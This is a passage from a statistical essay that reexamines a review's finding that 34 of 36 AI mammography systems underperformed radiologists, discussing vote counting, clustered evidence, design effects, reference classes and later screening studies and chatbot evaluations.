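The same gap affects the review's other count, in which all 36 systems were less accurate than two or more radiologists together. Freeman and colleagues state that only the two Swedish studies compared AI with a consensus decision. American practice relies on one reader, so there was no consensus to compare Google's system with. On the reconstruction above, the count should be 35 of 35. A diagram in the review may show how the extra system was included. It gives a shortfall of 3.1 points against consensus for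 a study of 3,097 women, the size of the American study, but the results table gives the same 3.1 points as the difference between AI-1 and the Swedish consensus.

The correction barely changes the statistics, raising the rule-of-three limit from 8.3% to 8.6%. One of the 35 verdicts is also less certain than it appears. AI-1 had a sensitivity of 81.9%, compared with 85.0% for the consensus, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.11), although the consensus also had higher specificity.

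### Counting verdicts instead of measuring gaps

Statisticians call this way of summarising evidence vote counting. It labels each system "better" or "worse" and tallies the labels, ignoring how large each gap was and how certain each verdict is. An entry with an AUC of 0.54 counts as much as the ensemble.

If every AI system were exactly as accurate as the radiologist, their measured results would still differ slightly by chance, and about half of the systems would score lower than the radiologist. A study that judged them on these results alone would report that around 50% of AI systems were less accurate than a radiologist. That would be true of the measurements, but readers would probably conclude, wrongly, that half of the systems were inferior.

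In Salim's study, two of three AI systems were less accurate than the first radiologist. That count is no evidence by itself, because even if all three systems truly equalled the radiologist, there would be a one in two chance of two or more coming out behind. The size of the gaps, which the count leaves out, is strong evidence. AI-2 and AI-3 found 77 and 74 fewer cancers than the first radiologist, gaps of about 10 percentage points, whereas chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points between equal readers in a sample of this size.

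A count as lopsided as 34 of 36 rules out equality. If the systems were independent and each had an even chance of coming out behind, 34 or more would do so about once in 100 million trials. Most of them shared the same images and the same radiologists, so the real odds are less extreme. But even a very unlikely tally shows only that the systems were generally worse, not how much worse.

Vote counting handles close results badly, and later studies contain such results. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the researchers set an AI system's threshold to match the first reader's specificity of 97.6%. The system's sensitivity was then 68.3%, compared with 68.6% for the reader, a difference of about four of the 1,254 cancers in the sample. A tally based on the measured values would count this system as a failure.

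*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study, shows that the verdict can also depend on which measure the researchers hold equal. At the first reader's sensitivity, the AI system had a specificity of 97.5%, compared with 97.7% for the reader. This gap of only 0.2 percentage points was statistically significant (P < 0.0001) because the sample was so large. At the first reader's specificity, the system had a sensitivity of 62.6%, compared with 63.5% for the reader, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.43). The system would therefore count as clearly worse under the DREAM challenge's method, but not clearly different under Salim's. The second reader did better than the first on both measures and would have been harder to match.

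Vote counting can also favour AI. In one of the five laboratory studies, an AI system had a sensitivity of 80%, compared with an average of 77% for nine Dutch radiologists. The system was counted as one of the five that beat the radiologists, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 6.2 points worse for the AI to 12.6 points better.

One remedy is to decide in advance how large a shortfall would matter. A system passes a non-inferiority test if the data show that it isn't worse than the comparator by more than a chosen margin. The British study of Google's system used a margin of 5%. The system had higher sensitivity than the first reader (54.1% versus 43.7%) and slightly lower specificity (94.3% versus 95.2%). It passed on both measures, although it would have seemed less accurate than the reader if judged only by its measured specificity.

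A margin of five percentage points would change only one of the 34 verdicts for certain. The ensemble's specificity was 4.2 points below the first Swedish radiologist's, so it would pass, and the count of failures would fall to 33 of 36, or 92%. It would pass despite flagging 7.5% of healthy women, compared with the radiologist's 3.3%. When radiologists recall so few healthy women, a system can produce more than twice as many false alarms and still be within a five-point margin.

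Most of the gaps in the DREAM challenge were so large that no reasonable margin would turn the failures into passes, which is the best reply to the charge of vote counting. The winning entry flagged 12% of healthy women in Sweden, nearly four times as many as the first radiologist. On the American images, the best entry flagged 31.5%, compared with 9.5% for the radiologists. Most of the other entries were much worse at distinguishing women with cancer from healthy women, so their false alarm rates at the same sensitivity were very probably higher.

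The way the studies confirmed cancer doesn't fully explain the AI systems' lower specificity either. Women had a biopsy if the original radiologists were suspicious, but not if only the AI system was, so a real cancer that only the AI system flagged would have been recorded as a false alarm if no symptoms appeared within the follow-up period. Freeman and colleagues thought that this was more likely to make the specificity of AI look too low than too high. But nearly nine in every 100 women recorded as healthy would need to have had an undetected cancer to close a gap of 8.7 points, and the study found cancer in only 1.1% of the women.

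The objection to vote counting is therefore correct as a point of method, but accepting it would change few of the 34 verdicts. The main problem with vote counting is that "94%" doesn't show readers how differently the systems failed. Two commercial systems missed about 75 more cancers than a radiologist, an ensemble doubled the false alarms, and a group of competition entries performed close to chance.

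### The combination that the reviewers left out

The count leaves out the most favourable result for AI in the DREAM challenge. Schaffter and colleagues built another program that used a statistical formula to weight and combine the scores of the eight best entries and the radiologist's decision (1 for recall, 0 for no recall) into a new score. At the same sensitivity as the first Swedish radiologist, its specificity was 98.5%, compared with 96.7% for the radiologist alone. On the American images, its specificity was 92%, compared with 90.5%.

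Schaffter and colleagues made this their main finding. They estimated that such a combination could spare more than half a million American women a year from unnecessary further tests. The competition behind their paper on the promise of AI alongside a radiologist also supplied most of the failures in another paper's count of AI systems working alone.

Freeman and colleagues excluded the combination because it was a simulation. No radiologist had seen the AI scores. The program adjusted decisions the radiologists had made years earlier, and a radiologist who knew an AI system was also reading the mammogram might decide differently, perhaps by relying on it too much. Schaffter and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation. The exclusion also followed a general rule in the review's methods, so it doesn't seem intended to remove an inconvenient result. Adding the combination to the reconstructed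 count would give 34 of 37, or 92%.

The combination didn't help when two radiologists had already agreed on a decision. Its specificity was 98.1%, compared with 98.5% for the consensus alone. Schaffter and colleagues suggested that the formula gave the human decision too little weight, because they had trained it on the decisions of single radiologists.

This excluded result offers another way to arrive at 36. The two Swedish studies contain 31 competition entries, the ensemble and three commercial systems, which makes 35. Adding the combination of the ensemble and the first radiologist makes 36, and the two successes would then be AI-1 and the combination. That would explain why the discussion mentions only two studies, and why all 36 could have lost to a consensus of radiologists. But the abstract names three studies, and Freeman and colleagues say in a footnote that they excluded the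 combined results, so the count that includes Google's system is more likely. Both counts give 34 of 36, but the second success is an AI system working alone in the count with Google's system, and a radiologist's decision adjusted by a formula in the other.

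## Do 36 systems amount to 36 independent observations?

The interval of 82% to 98% for 34 of 36 assumes that the AI systems are independent, so that the verdict on one gives no information about the verdict on any other. That is hard to believe here, because 32 of the 36 appear to come from the DREAM challenge, whose organisers ran the entries on the same mammograms and compared them with the same radiologists' decisions. Observations that share a dataset, a study or a developer tend to have similar results. Statisticians call this clustering, and an extra observation from the same cluster adds less information than an independent one would.

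Surveys that sample several patients from each doctor's practice have the same problem. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all the patients in a practice are identical and measuring a second one would add no information.

### Why systems tested together tend to fail together

Systems tested together are compared with the same radiologists. If the Swedish radiologists were unusually good, they would have been harder for every DREAM entry to outperform. The American radiologists in McKinney's study were easier to outperform, and any other system tested alongside Google's would have had the same advantage.

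The entries also read the same images. The best one had an AUC of 0.86 on the American images and 0.90 on the Swedish ones, and Schaffter and colleagues thought the longer interval between screenings in Sweden made the cancers there easier to find. The ranking of the entries hardly changed, as one would expect if the images made the task easier or harder for all of them alike. Chance is a poor explanation for the failures, because the Swedish test included 67,228 women without cancer, too many for chance to produce a gap of nearly nine percentage points in specificity, and the best entry also did worse than the radiologists on the American images.

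Shared training data could explain more. The organisers offered every team the same American training images. Together with the leaderboard images, these included only 669 women with cancer, so teams that relied on them had the same shortage of cancer examples. The overlap was only partial, because one leading team trained its system entirely on outside images with the tumours marked, and the winning team started with outside images before refining its system on the organisers' data.

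Some systems also share components. The DREAM ensemble would almost certainly miss any tumour that all eight of its component programs missed, yet it counts as an extra system. A company could also be counted twice. Staff from Therapixel and Lunit co-authored Schaffter's paper, and both companies had commercial mammography systems by 2020. *External Evaluation of 3 Commercial Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Salim, Wåhlin and colleagues, 2020) tested three anonymous products on Swedish mammograms, and either company could have supplied one of them.

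Those mammograms came largely from the same women. Freeman and colleagues say of three Swedish studies in their review that "they represent only one rather than three separate cohorts". Two of these studies account for 35 of the 36 systems, and the third tested AI only as a filter. The first radiologist's sensitivity and specificity each differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points between those two studies. Because the samples overlap, the review's total of 79,910 women counts some women twice. If every woman in Salim's sample was also in the DREAM data, the studies behind that total covered only 71,105 different women.

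The overlap helps narrow down the cause of the failures. AI-1, the best of the three commercial systems, found more cancers than the first radiologist in this cohort, so failure was not inevitable with these women and these radiologists. That points towards conditions specific to the competition, such as its limited training data and its early date.

### How many independent systems the 36 are worth

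The intracluster correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the members of a cluster are. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters:

ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between clusters and σ² the variance within them. ρ ranges from 0, when two systems from the same study are no more alike than two from different studies, to 1, when every system in a study gets the same verdict.

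The design effect converts this correlation into lost precision. It is the variance of a result from a clustered sample divided by the variance that the same number of independent observations would give, as *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* explains. With m observations in each cluster, it is approximately:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

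Even a tiny correlation between members of the same cluster matters when clusters are large. In an example from *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 increases the standard error by only 4% when each cluster has 10 members, but more than triples it when each has 1,000.

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. The 36 systems form clusters of 32, 3 and 1. Because these sizes are so unequal, m has to be an average weighted by size:

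m = (32² + 3² + 1²)/36 = 28.7

This is the average size of the study that a randomly chosen system belongs to. The ordinary average of 12 systems per study would be misleading because almost all the systems belong to the largest study. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 27.7 × 0.1, or about 3.8, and the effective sample size is 36/3.8, or about 9.5.

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% interval for 94% |
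|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 36 | 82% to 98% |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 28 | 80% to 99% |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 9.5 | 64% to 99% |
| 0.5 | 14.9 | 2.4 | 35% to 100% |
| 1 | 28.7 | 1.3 | 22% to 100% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula with the effective sample size in place of 36, which gives only a rough estimate for such small numbers. In the last row, the three studies count as only 1.3 observations because the pooled percentage depends heavily on the DREAM challenge. Treating the two Swedish studies as one cluster of 35 systems lowers the effective sample size slightly, to 8.4 at a correlation of 0.1 and 2.1 at 0.5.

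The correlations in the table are all assumed, because three clusters are too few to estimate the real one. A standard formula based on the analysis of variance gives 0.89 for these data, but it would give 0.64 if the verdict on Google's system alone were reversed, so the estimate is of no practical use. The table shows only that the interval of 82% to 98% is the narrowest of a wide range of possible intervals, and that even a modest correlation would make it much too narrow.

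More entries in the same competition would have helped very little, because the effective sample size of a cluster approaches 1/ρ as the cluster grows, where ρ is the correlation between systems within it. If ρ is 0.1, a single study can't provide more information than 10 independent systems would, even if it tests thousands.

### Failure rates by study

The pooled percentage combines three very different results.

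| Study | Less accurate than one radiologist | Failure rate | Share of the 36 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM challenge | 32 of 32 | 100% | 89% |
| Salim and colleagues | 2 of 3 | 67% | 8% |
| McKinney and colleagues | 0 of 1 | 0% | 3% |

None of the three studies had a failure rate of 94%. The pooled figure is close to the DREAM result because 89% of the systems came from that study. Weighting the studies equally would give an average of 56%, but Google's single system would then count as much as all 32 from the DREAM competition. No choice of weights solves this, because the studies tested different kinds of system, set the thresholds by different rules and used radiologists from two countries. Any of these differences could explain why the failure rates differ, and three studies are too few to separate their effects.

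A multilevel model, one method for clustered data, assumes that the true failure rate varies from study to study, and estimates both the average rate and the spread around it. It also pulls extreme results from tiny studies towards the average, so Google's 0 of 1 wouldn't lead to an estimated failure rate of 0% for systems of that kind. But here it would have to estimate the spread from three results, two of which are 100% and 0%. Different software settings could give very different estimates, and a Bayesian estimate would depend mostly on the prior.

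A cluster bootstrap makes fewer assumptions. The analyst draws three studies at random from the three available, allowing repeats, pools their systems and calculates the percentage, then repeats this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Three studies allow only 27 possible sequences of draws, so the calculation can be checked by hand. In 19 of them, the DREAM challenge appears at least once and the failure rate is between 94% and 100%. In the other eight, the rate is between 0% and 67%. Drawing Google's study three times gives 0%, and drawing the DREAM challenge three times gives 100%. Each has a probability of 3.7%. Because this is more than the 2.5% that the usual 95% interval leaves out at each end, the interval runs from 0% to 100%.

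That interval is useless as an estimate, but it fairly describes how little we can infer from three studies about the failure rate in a fourth. It is no reason to doubt the individual verdicts.

### Percentages of chatbot answers

Studies of medical chatbots often test even fewer systems, but they ask each one many questions and report a percentage of responses. The denominator is then much larger than the number of systems.

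*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (Ying, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied answers about injuries to the triangular fibrocartilage complex (TFCC), which helps to stabilise the wrist. On August 3, 2026, the researchers entered 11 common searches, such as "tfcc tear" and "tfcc surgery", into ChatGPT 5.5, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity. Eight of the 44 responses (18.2%) contained inaccurate or misleading statements, though none met their criterion for potentially harmful advice.

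The 44 responses came from four models that each answered 11 questions once. Treating them as 44 independent observations gives a Wilson interval of 10% to 32%. But Copilot and Gemini each gave four inaccurate answers out of 11 (36%), while ChatGPT and Perplexity gave none, so the overall rate of 18% doesn't match any of the four. The difference between four errors and none in 11 answers is not statistically significant (P = 0.09), and a model with no errors in 11 answers could still have a true error rate as high as 24%.

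The responses also cluster by question, since the chatbots may well have trouble with the same searches. When Ying and colleagues compared quality scores, they accounted for this by matching the four answers to each search. The 18.2% is a simple share of the responses and is not adjusted for this clustering.

In other studies the questions matter more than the choice of chatbot. Tiller and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025 and rated 49.6% of the 250 responses as problematic. Overall quality didn't differ significantly between the chatbots (P = 0.566), but it differed greatly between topics, with the best answers on vaccines and cancer and the worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the about 49 highly problematic responses,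 according to BMJ Group's press release about the study, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The researchers had designed their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the 49.6% depends heavily on what they chose to ask.

Such counts are also easy to confuse. The press release reports that 29 of 50 responses (58%) from the chatbot Grok were highly problematic. According to ScienceAlert, 58% were problematic to any degree, which fits the published totals much better.

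### Why asking again adds less than it seems to

Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so some researchers ask each question several times. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* describes asking Copilot and Gemini the same patient questions three times each. Gemini refused to answer some questions once, twice or all three times. Repeating a question reveals inconsistency that a single answer can't show, but it doesn't increase the number of questions or models tested.

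Much of the current advice on this comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The uncertainty then comes from which questions were sampled and from how the model's answers to a given question vary. Repeating the questions reduces only the uncertainty from varying answers. In Miller's example, each answer is right or wrong, and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question K times instead of once multiplies the variance of the average score by (1 + 2/K)/3. Ten answers per question reduce the variance by 60%, whereas ten times as many independent questions would reduce it by 90%. Even unlimited repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises averaging the repeated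 answers to each question first, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

Related questions need a different correction, the clustered standard error, which Miller borrowed from the social sciences:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s_i and s_j are the scores on two questions, and s̄ is the average score. The sum includes every ordered pair of different questions from the same cluster. If questions in a cluster tend to be all easy or all hard for the model, the products are mostly positive and the standard error rises.

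Miller calculated clustered standard errors for results from Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. Its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, a design effect of about 9.3, so the 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, and only 1.10 for another reading test. For the 36 breast screening systems, treating each study as a cluster raises the standard error from 3.8 to 6.1 percentage points. This is probably still too low, because the method is reliable only with many clusters.

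Using the same questions for every model can also make comparisons between models more precise. When two models tend to do badly on the same questions, much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out of the difference between their scores. In one of Miller's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between the scores reduces the variance of that difference by a third. A shared set of images was therefore the right design for the DREAM organisers, who wanted to rank their entries. It becomes a problem only when someone counts the entries as separate pieces of evidence about AI in general.

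*evalci* (2026) describes a software package for methods like Miller's and says that every routine in the package is decades old. Some medical researchers already use similar corrections. *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine* compared five chatbots on 15 questions using a statistical model that accounted for clustering by question. This makes the comparison between those five more reliable, but five is still a very small sample of chatbots.

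### Do different models make different mistakes?

Even models from different companies may not be independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60%. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

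Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A count of failures depends on whether they go wrong on the same questions, so the 60% is not an intracluster correlation and can't go into the design effect formula. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, because even unrelated models would tend to choose a plausible wrong option. The result still makes it unsafe to assume that five chatbots from five companies provide five independent observations.

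A hiring simulation in the same paper gives a rough idea of the possible loss. Each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers ranking at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With the language models, around 20% got none, about as many as with five or six employers ranking at random. This comparison exaggerates the effect of shared errors, because the models should agree in ranking poorly qualified applicants low.

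Correlated errors can also distort a study's scoring. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company. A medical study that uses one chatbot to grade others could therefore report too few failures, and testing more chatbots wouldn't correct the error.

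## To which other AI systems does the figure apply?

Of the 36 AI systems that researchers tested, 34 (94%) were less accurate than a radiologist. The percentage could be used to describe those 36 systems, to estimate the share among all systems that existed by 2021, or to predict how a system on sale today would perform. Each use has a different target population, which is the set of systems, tested or not, that the conclusion is about. The count is good evidence for the first use but much weaker evidence for the other two.

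### The 36 systems that researchers tested

A description of the 36 systems doesn't need a confidence interval to account for which systems were chosen, because it isn't a claim about any others. Similarly, a teacher who reports that 34 of 36 pupils passed an exam doesn't add a margin of error.

Each verdict is still subject to some chance error, because a system's accuracy on a few thousand women only approximates its accuracy on all the women it might screen. Freeman and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity of 78.9% to 84.6% for AI-1, 63.5% to 70.4% for AI-2 and 63.9% to 70.8% for AI-3, the three commercial systems, compared with 74.2% to 80.4% for the first radiologist. AI-2 and AI-3 were clearly worse than the radiologist, but another sample of women might have reversed AI-1's narrow win and made the count 35 of 36. Few of the other verdicts were that close, so the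 count, as a description of these 36 systems, is more certain than the interval of 82% to 98% suggests.

### All the systems that existed by 2021

An estimate for all the systems of the period depends on how many there were, and it is unclear what counts as one system. For example, the review's tables include three versions of Transpara, a commercial product, which could count as one system or three.

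Suppose there were 60 systems and a researcher drew 36 of them at random. In the finite-population view, the 60 are fixed, and the only uncertainty about the share concerns the 24 that the researcher didn't test. The ordinary standard error is too large here because it assumes an unlimited population. Statisticians multiply it by the finite population correction:

√((N − n)/(N − 1))

N is the size of the population and n is the size of the sample. For a sample of 36 systems out of 60, the correction is √(24/59), or 0.64, which reduces the standard error from 3.8 to 2.4 percentage points. An exact calculation gives a 95% interval of 52 to 58 for the number of systems among the 60 that are less accurate, or 87% to 97%.

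The correction is valid only if the tested systems were drawn at random. If they were not, the share of all 60 systems that fell short of the radiologist could be anywhere from 57% (34 of 60, if all 24 untested systems matched the radiologist) to 97% (58 of 60, if none did).

| Systems in existence | Standard error after a random draw | Possible shares without a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 points | 94% |
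| 60 | 2.4 points | 57% to 97% |
| 100 | 3.1 points | 34% to 98% |
| 1,000 | 3.8 points | 3% to 99.8% |

If the tested systems were drawn at random from a much larger population, the size of that population has little effect on the uncertainty in its estimated failure rate. Otherwise, each untested system widens the range of possible failure rates, because it could either pass or fail.

In the superpopulation view, even a complete list of systems is a sample from a process in which particular teams, training images and methods could easily have produced slightly different systems. The aim is to estimate the failure rate of that process, so some uncertainty would remain even if researchers had tested every system in existence, and the correction doesn't apply. The interval of 82% to 98% fits this view. It could indicate how hard it was to build a good system at the time, but only if one process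 had produced all 36, and here a competition produced most of them and companies produced the rest.

### Is the interval false rigour?

The 36 systems are a convenience sample, because the reviewers counted those that happened to have results available. There is a good argument for giving no confidence interval for such a sample. The 95% in a 95% interval is how often the method would capture the true value over repeated random draws, and nobody drew these systems at random. The interval also makes the figure look more scientific while leaving out what may be the largest error, which comes from how the systems were selected.

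That error can be large. Suppose that competition entries always fall short and other systems fall short half the time, as in the reconstructed count. If the target population contained equal numbers of both, its true failure rate would be 75%, which is outside the interval. A sample 100 times as large with the same mix would narrow the interval to about 1.5 points, but the estimate would still be 94%, which is 19 points too high.

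The usual reply is that the interval still gives a lower limit on the uncertainty. Readers who see only "94%" may take it as exact, whereas the interval shows that even 36 random draws from a large population would have left a range of 16 or 17 points. This justifies the interval's width if the target population is much larger than 36, but not its position, because a biased selection moves the whole interval. It is therefore proper to report the interval as the minimum uncertainty, but not as the likely range for all AI systems.

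### Predicting the next system

In the 18th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula for predicting the next event in a series, and applied it to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. His rule of succession starts from a uniform prior, in which every failure rate is equally likely. After s failures among n systems, the probability that the next system fails is:

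(s + 1)/(n + 2)

For 34 of 36, this gives 35/38, or 92%. The formula comes from averaging the possible failure rates, each weighted by how well it fits the data. If the true rate is p, the probability of 34 failures and two successes is proportional to p³⁴(1 − p)², so the average is:

∫p³⁵(1 − p)² dp ÷ ∫p³⁴(1 − p)² dp = 35/38

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The answer is slightly below 94% because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one failure and one success to the data.

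One system has a 92% chance of failing, but a buyer who can test several has a better chance of finding one that succeeds. By the same rule, the probability that the next ten systems all fail is 35/38 × 36/39 × … × 44/47, or 48%. The buyer would therefore have a 52% chance of finding at least one that matched a radiologist.

The rule applies only if the next system is exchangeable with the 36. Results are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. This is weaker than independence, because each result can still change what we expect of the next. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite series of exchangeable yes-or-no results behaves like independent draws with an unknown success rate, which is the situation Laplace's rule describes. In practice, systems are exchangeable if, apart from the results, we have no reason to expect any of them to do better or worse than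 the others.

What we know about a new commercial product should change how we expect it to perform. Its developers can draw on about nine more years of research than a team that entered the DREAM challenge in 2017. They can inspect their training images, which the organisers didn't let the teams do, and they can revise the product after each test. A company has also chosen to sell the product, whereas the count includes competition entries that performed barely better than chance.

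The 36 systems weren't even exchangeable with one another, because anyone who knew which ones came from the competition would have expected those to do worse than the rest.

### The reference class problem

The rule of succession gives a different prediction for each group to which a new system could belong.

| Group | Less accurate than one radiologist | Prediction for the next system |
|---|---|---|
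| All systems in the count | 34 of 36 | 92% |
| DREAM challenge | 32 of 32 | 97% |
| Commercial products in Salim's study | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| All systems from outside the competition | 2 of 4 | 50% |

A commercial product tested in 2021 would have belonged to three of these four groups, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which group's prediction to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). In his invented example, living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both statistics can be true, but they lead to opposite predictions for an Englishman with consumption.

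The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For a commercial mammography system, that would mean excluding the competition entries. The remaining class is more relevant, but it contains only three commercial products, and the Wilson interval for 2 of 3 runs from 21% to 94%.

Bayesian methods such as Laplace's rule also face the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it affects all the main accounts of probability, except versions that limit belief too little to give any guidance.

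A large group of AI systems can also be the wrong group to generalize from. In 2023 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) ran a far bigger competition than DREAM. Chen, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Algorithms Submitted in the 2023 RSNA Screening Mammography Breast Cancer*, evaluated 1,537 entries on images from 5,415 women. If the entries were independent, the margin of error for any percentage of them would be at most 2.5 percentage points. But the median entry had a sensitivity of only 27.6% and a specificity of 98.7%, and no hospital would buy a system that missed nearly three quarters of cancers.

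The conditions of the competition explain some of this. According to RSNA (2025), the teams had little time, relied on openly available training images, and set their thresholds to avoid false alarms. Combining the ten best entries raised sensitivity to 67.8%, with a specificity of 97.8%, which the researchers considered close to the performance of an average screening radiologist in Europe or Australia. Counting failures among the 1,537 entries would have given a precise and very high failure rate, even though ten of those entries combined performed at a roughly human level.

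### Later tests of AI reading alone

The 2021 review warned that results on AI soon go out of date, and the DREAM entries were already about four years old when it appeared. Later reviews are more favourable. *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes*, published in *BMJ Open* in December 2025, covers 31 studies and more than two million examinations. It found current systems broadly comparable to radiologists, but called for long-term studies before AI reads mammograms alone. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, also describes AI as similar to human readers when researchers compare it with the original decisions in ordinary screening. It cites one system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists, but that percentage is a share of radiologists, not of AI systems.

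*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* is more cautious. It notes that an earlier analysis of over a million examinations found that AI alone performed as well as a single radiologist, but that the analysis drew mainly on laboratory studies with extra cancer cases and on old mammograms that one person had read.

The table shows the gap between AI and a single radiologist in individual studies, in percentage points. A minus sign means the AI system did worse.

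| System | Sensitivity gap | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| DREAM winner, Sweden (in the 2021 review) | Set equal | −8.7 |
| AI-2, Sweden (in the 2021 review) | −10.4 | Set equal |
| Google, United Kingdom | +10.4 | −0.9 |
| Lunit, Denmark | −0.9 | Set equal |
| System tested in Norway | −0.3 | Set equal |
| System in a study of breast density | −2.8 | +15.4 |
| System in a study of double reading | −0.7 | −13.0 |

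The last two rows show how much the result depends on the comparator. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, the radiologists recalled 22.5% of women, three times the AI system's rate and eight times the rate of the Danish first readers, so their specificity was easy to exceed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, by contrast, the AI system's specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the average radiologist, at almost the same sensitivity. This recent system would probably count as another failure by the review's criterion.

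These five later results can't be used to update the failure rate, because they come from another convenience sample, but they do show that AI can match a radiologist. Every system counted in 2021 had performed worse than a group of radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that Google's system had higher sensitivity than the British readers' final decision after arbitration, and that its specificity was within the study's five-point margin. AuntMinnie reported that ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 55,581 women, also found AI alone on par with two radiologists.

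### Better systems or a fairer test?

Some of the improvement since 2021 may come from longer follow-up. A study with short follow-up counts mostly the cancers that radiologists found, so spotting cancers they missed does little to raise an AI system's measured performance. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI systems with pairs of Swedish radiologists. With 12 months of follow-up, the radiologists had found 93% of the cancers and outperformed all three systems. With 36 months, the radiologists had found 54%, and the systems matched them.

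The Swedish studies that supplied nearly all of the 36 systems followed women for 12 months after screening. The Danish study, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, followed them for 24, and its published figures allow a rough recalculation. With its specificity matched to the first readers', the AI system found 1,156 of the 1,475 cancers detected at screening, compared with 1,252 for the first readers, but it made up most of the difference on cancers that appeared later. If the study had counted only cancers found at screening or within 12 months, the system's sensitivity would have been 72.9%, compared with 76.7% for the first readers. On the same mammograms, the same system would have fairly clearly failed to match the first readers instead of nearly matching them.

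Longer follow-up can't explain all of the difference between the 2021 results and today's, because undetected cancers were too rare to account for the DREAM winner's low specificity. But those results come from different tests as well as different systems.

### From a published result to a particular hospital

Even a good result for a named product may not apply at another hospital. In its trial installation, Google's system recalled 11.3% of women at one British screening service and 12.3% at another, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the readers' 4.7% at both services.

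The make of scanner can cause similar problems. Schurz and colleagues set each system's threshold on images from one manufacturer's machines and applied it to images from another's. With thresholds set on Philips images, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers on GE images. With thresholds set on GE images, they found 11% to 33% more cancers on Philips images, but the false alarm rate rose by 63% to 442%.

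A buyer therefore needs results for a particular version of a product, at a stated threshold, on scanners like its own. A buyer can't get these from the 2021 count. Salim and colleagues also kept the three commercial systems anonymous, so a hospital couldn't find out which product had outperformed the first radiologist.

### Trials of radiologists using AI

The strongest evidence since 2021 comes from a Swedish randomised trial, but the trial addressed a different question. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI system assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

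Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it (P = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly less common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but chance could explain the difference.

Radiologists took part in both groups, so 80.5% is the sensitivity of radiologists working with AI. It does not contradict the 94% or show how the AI system would have performed alone.

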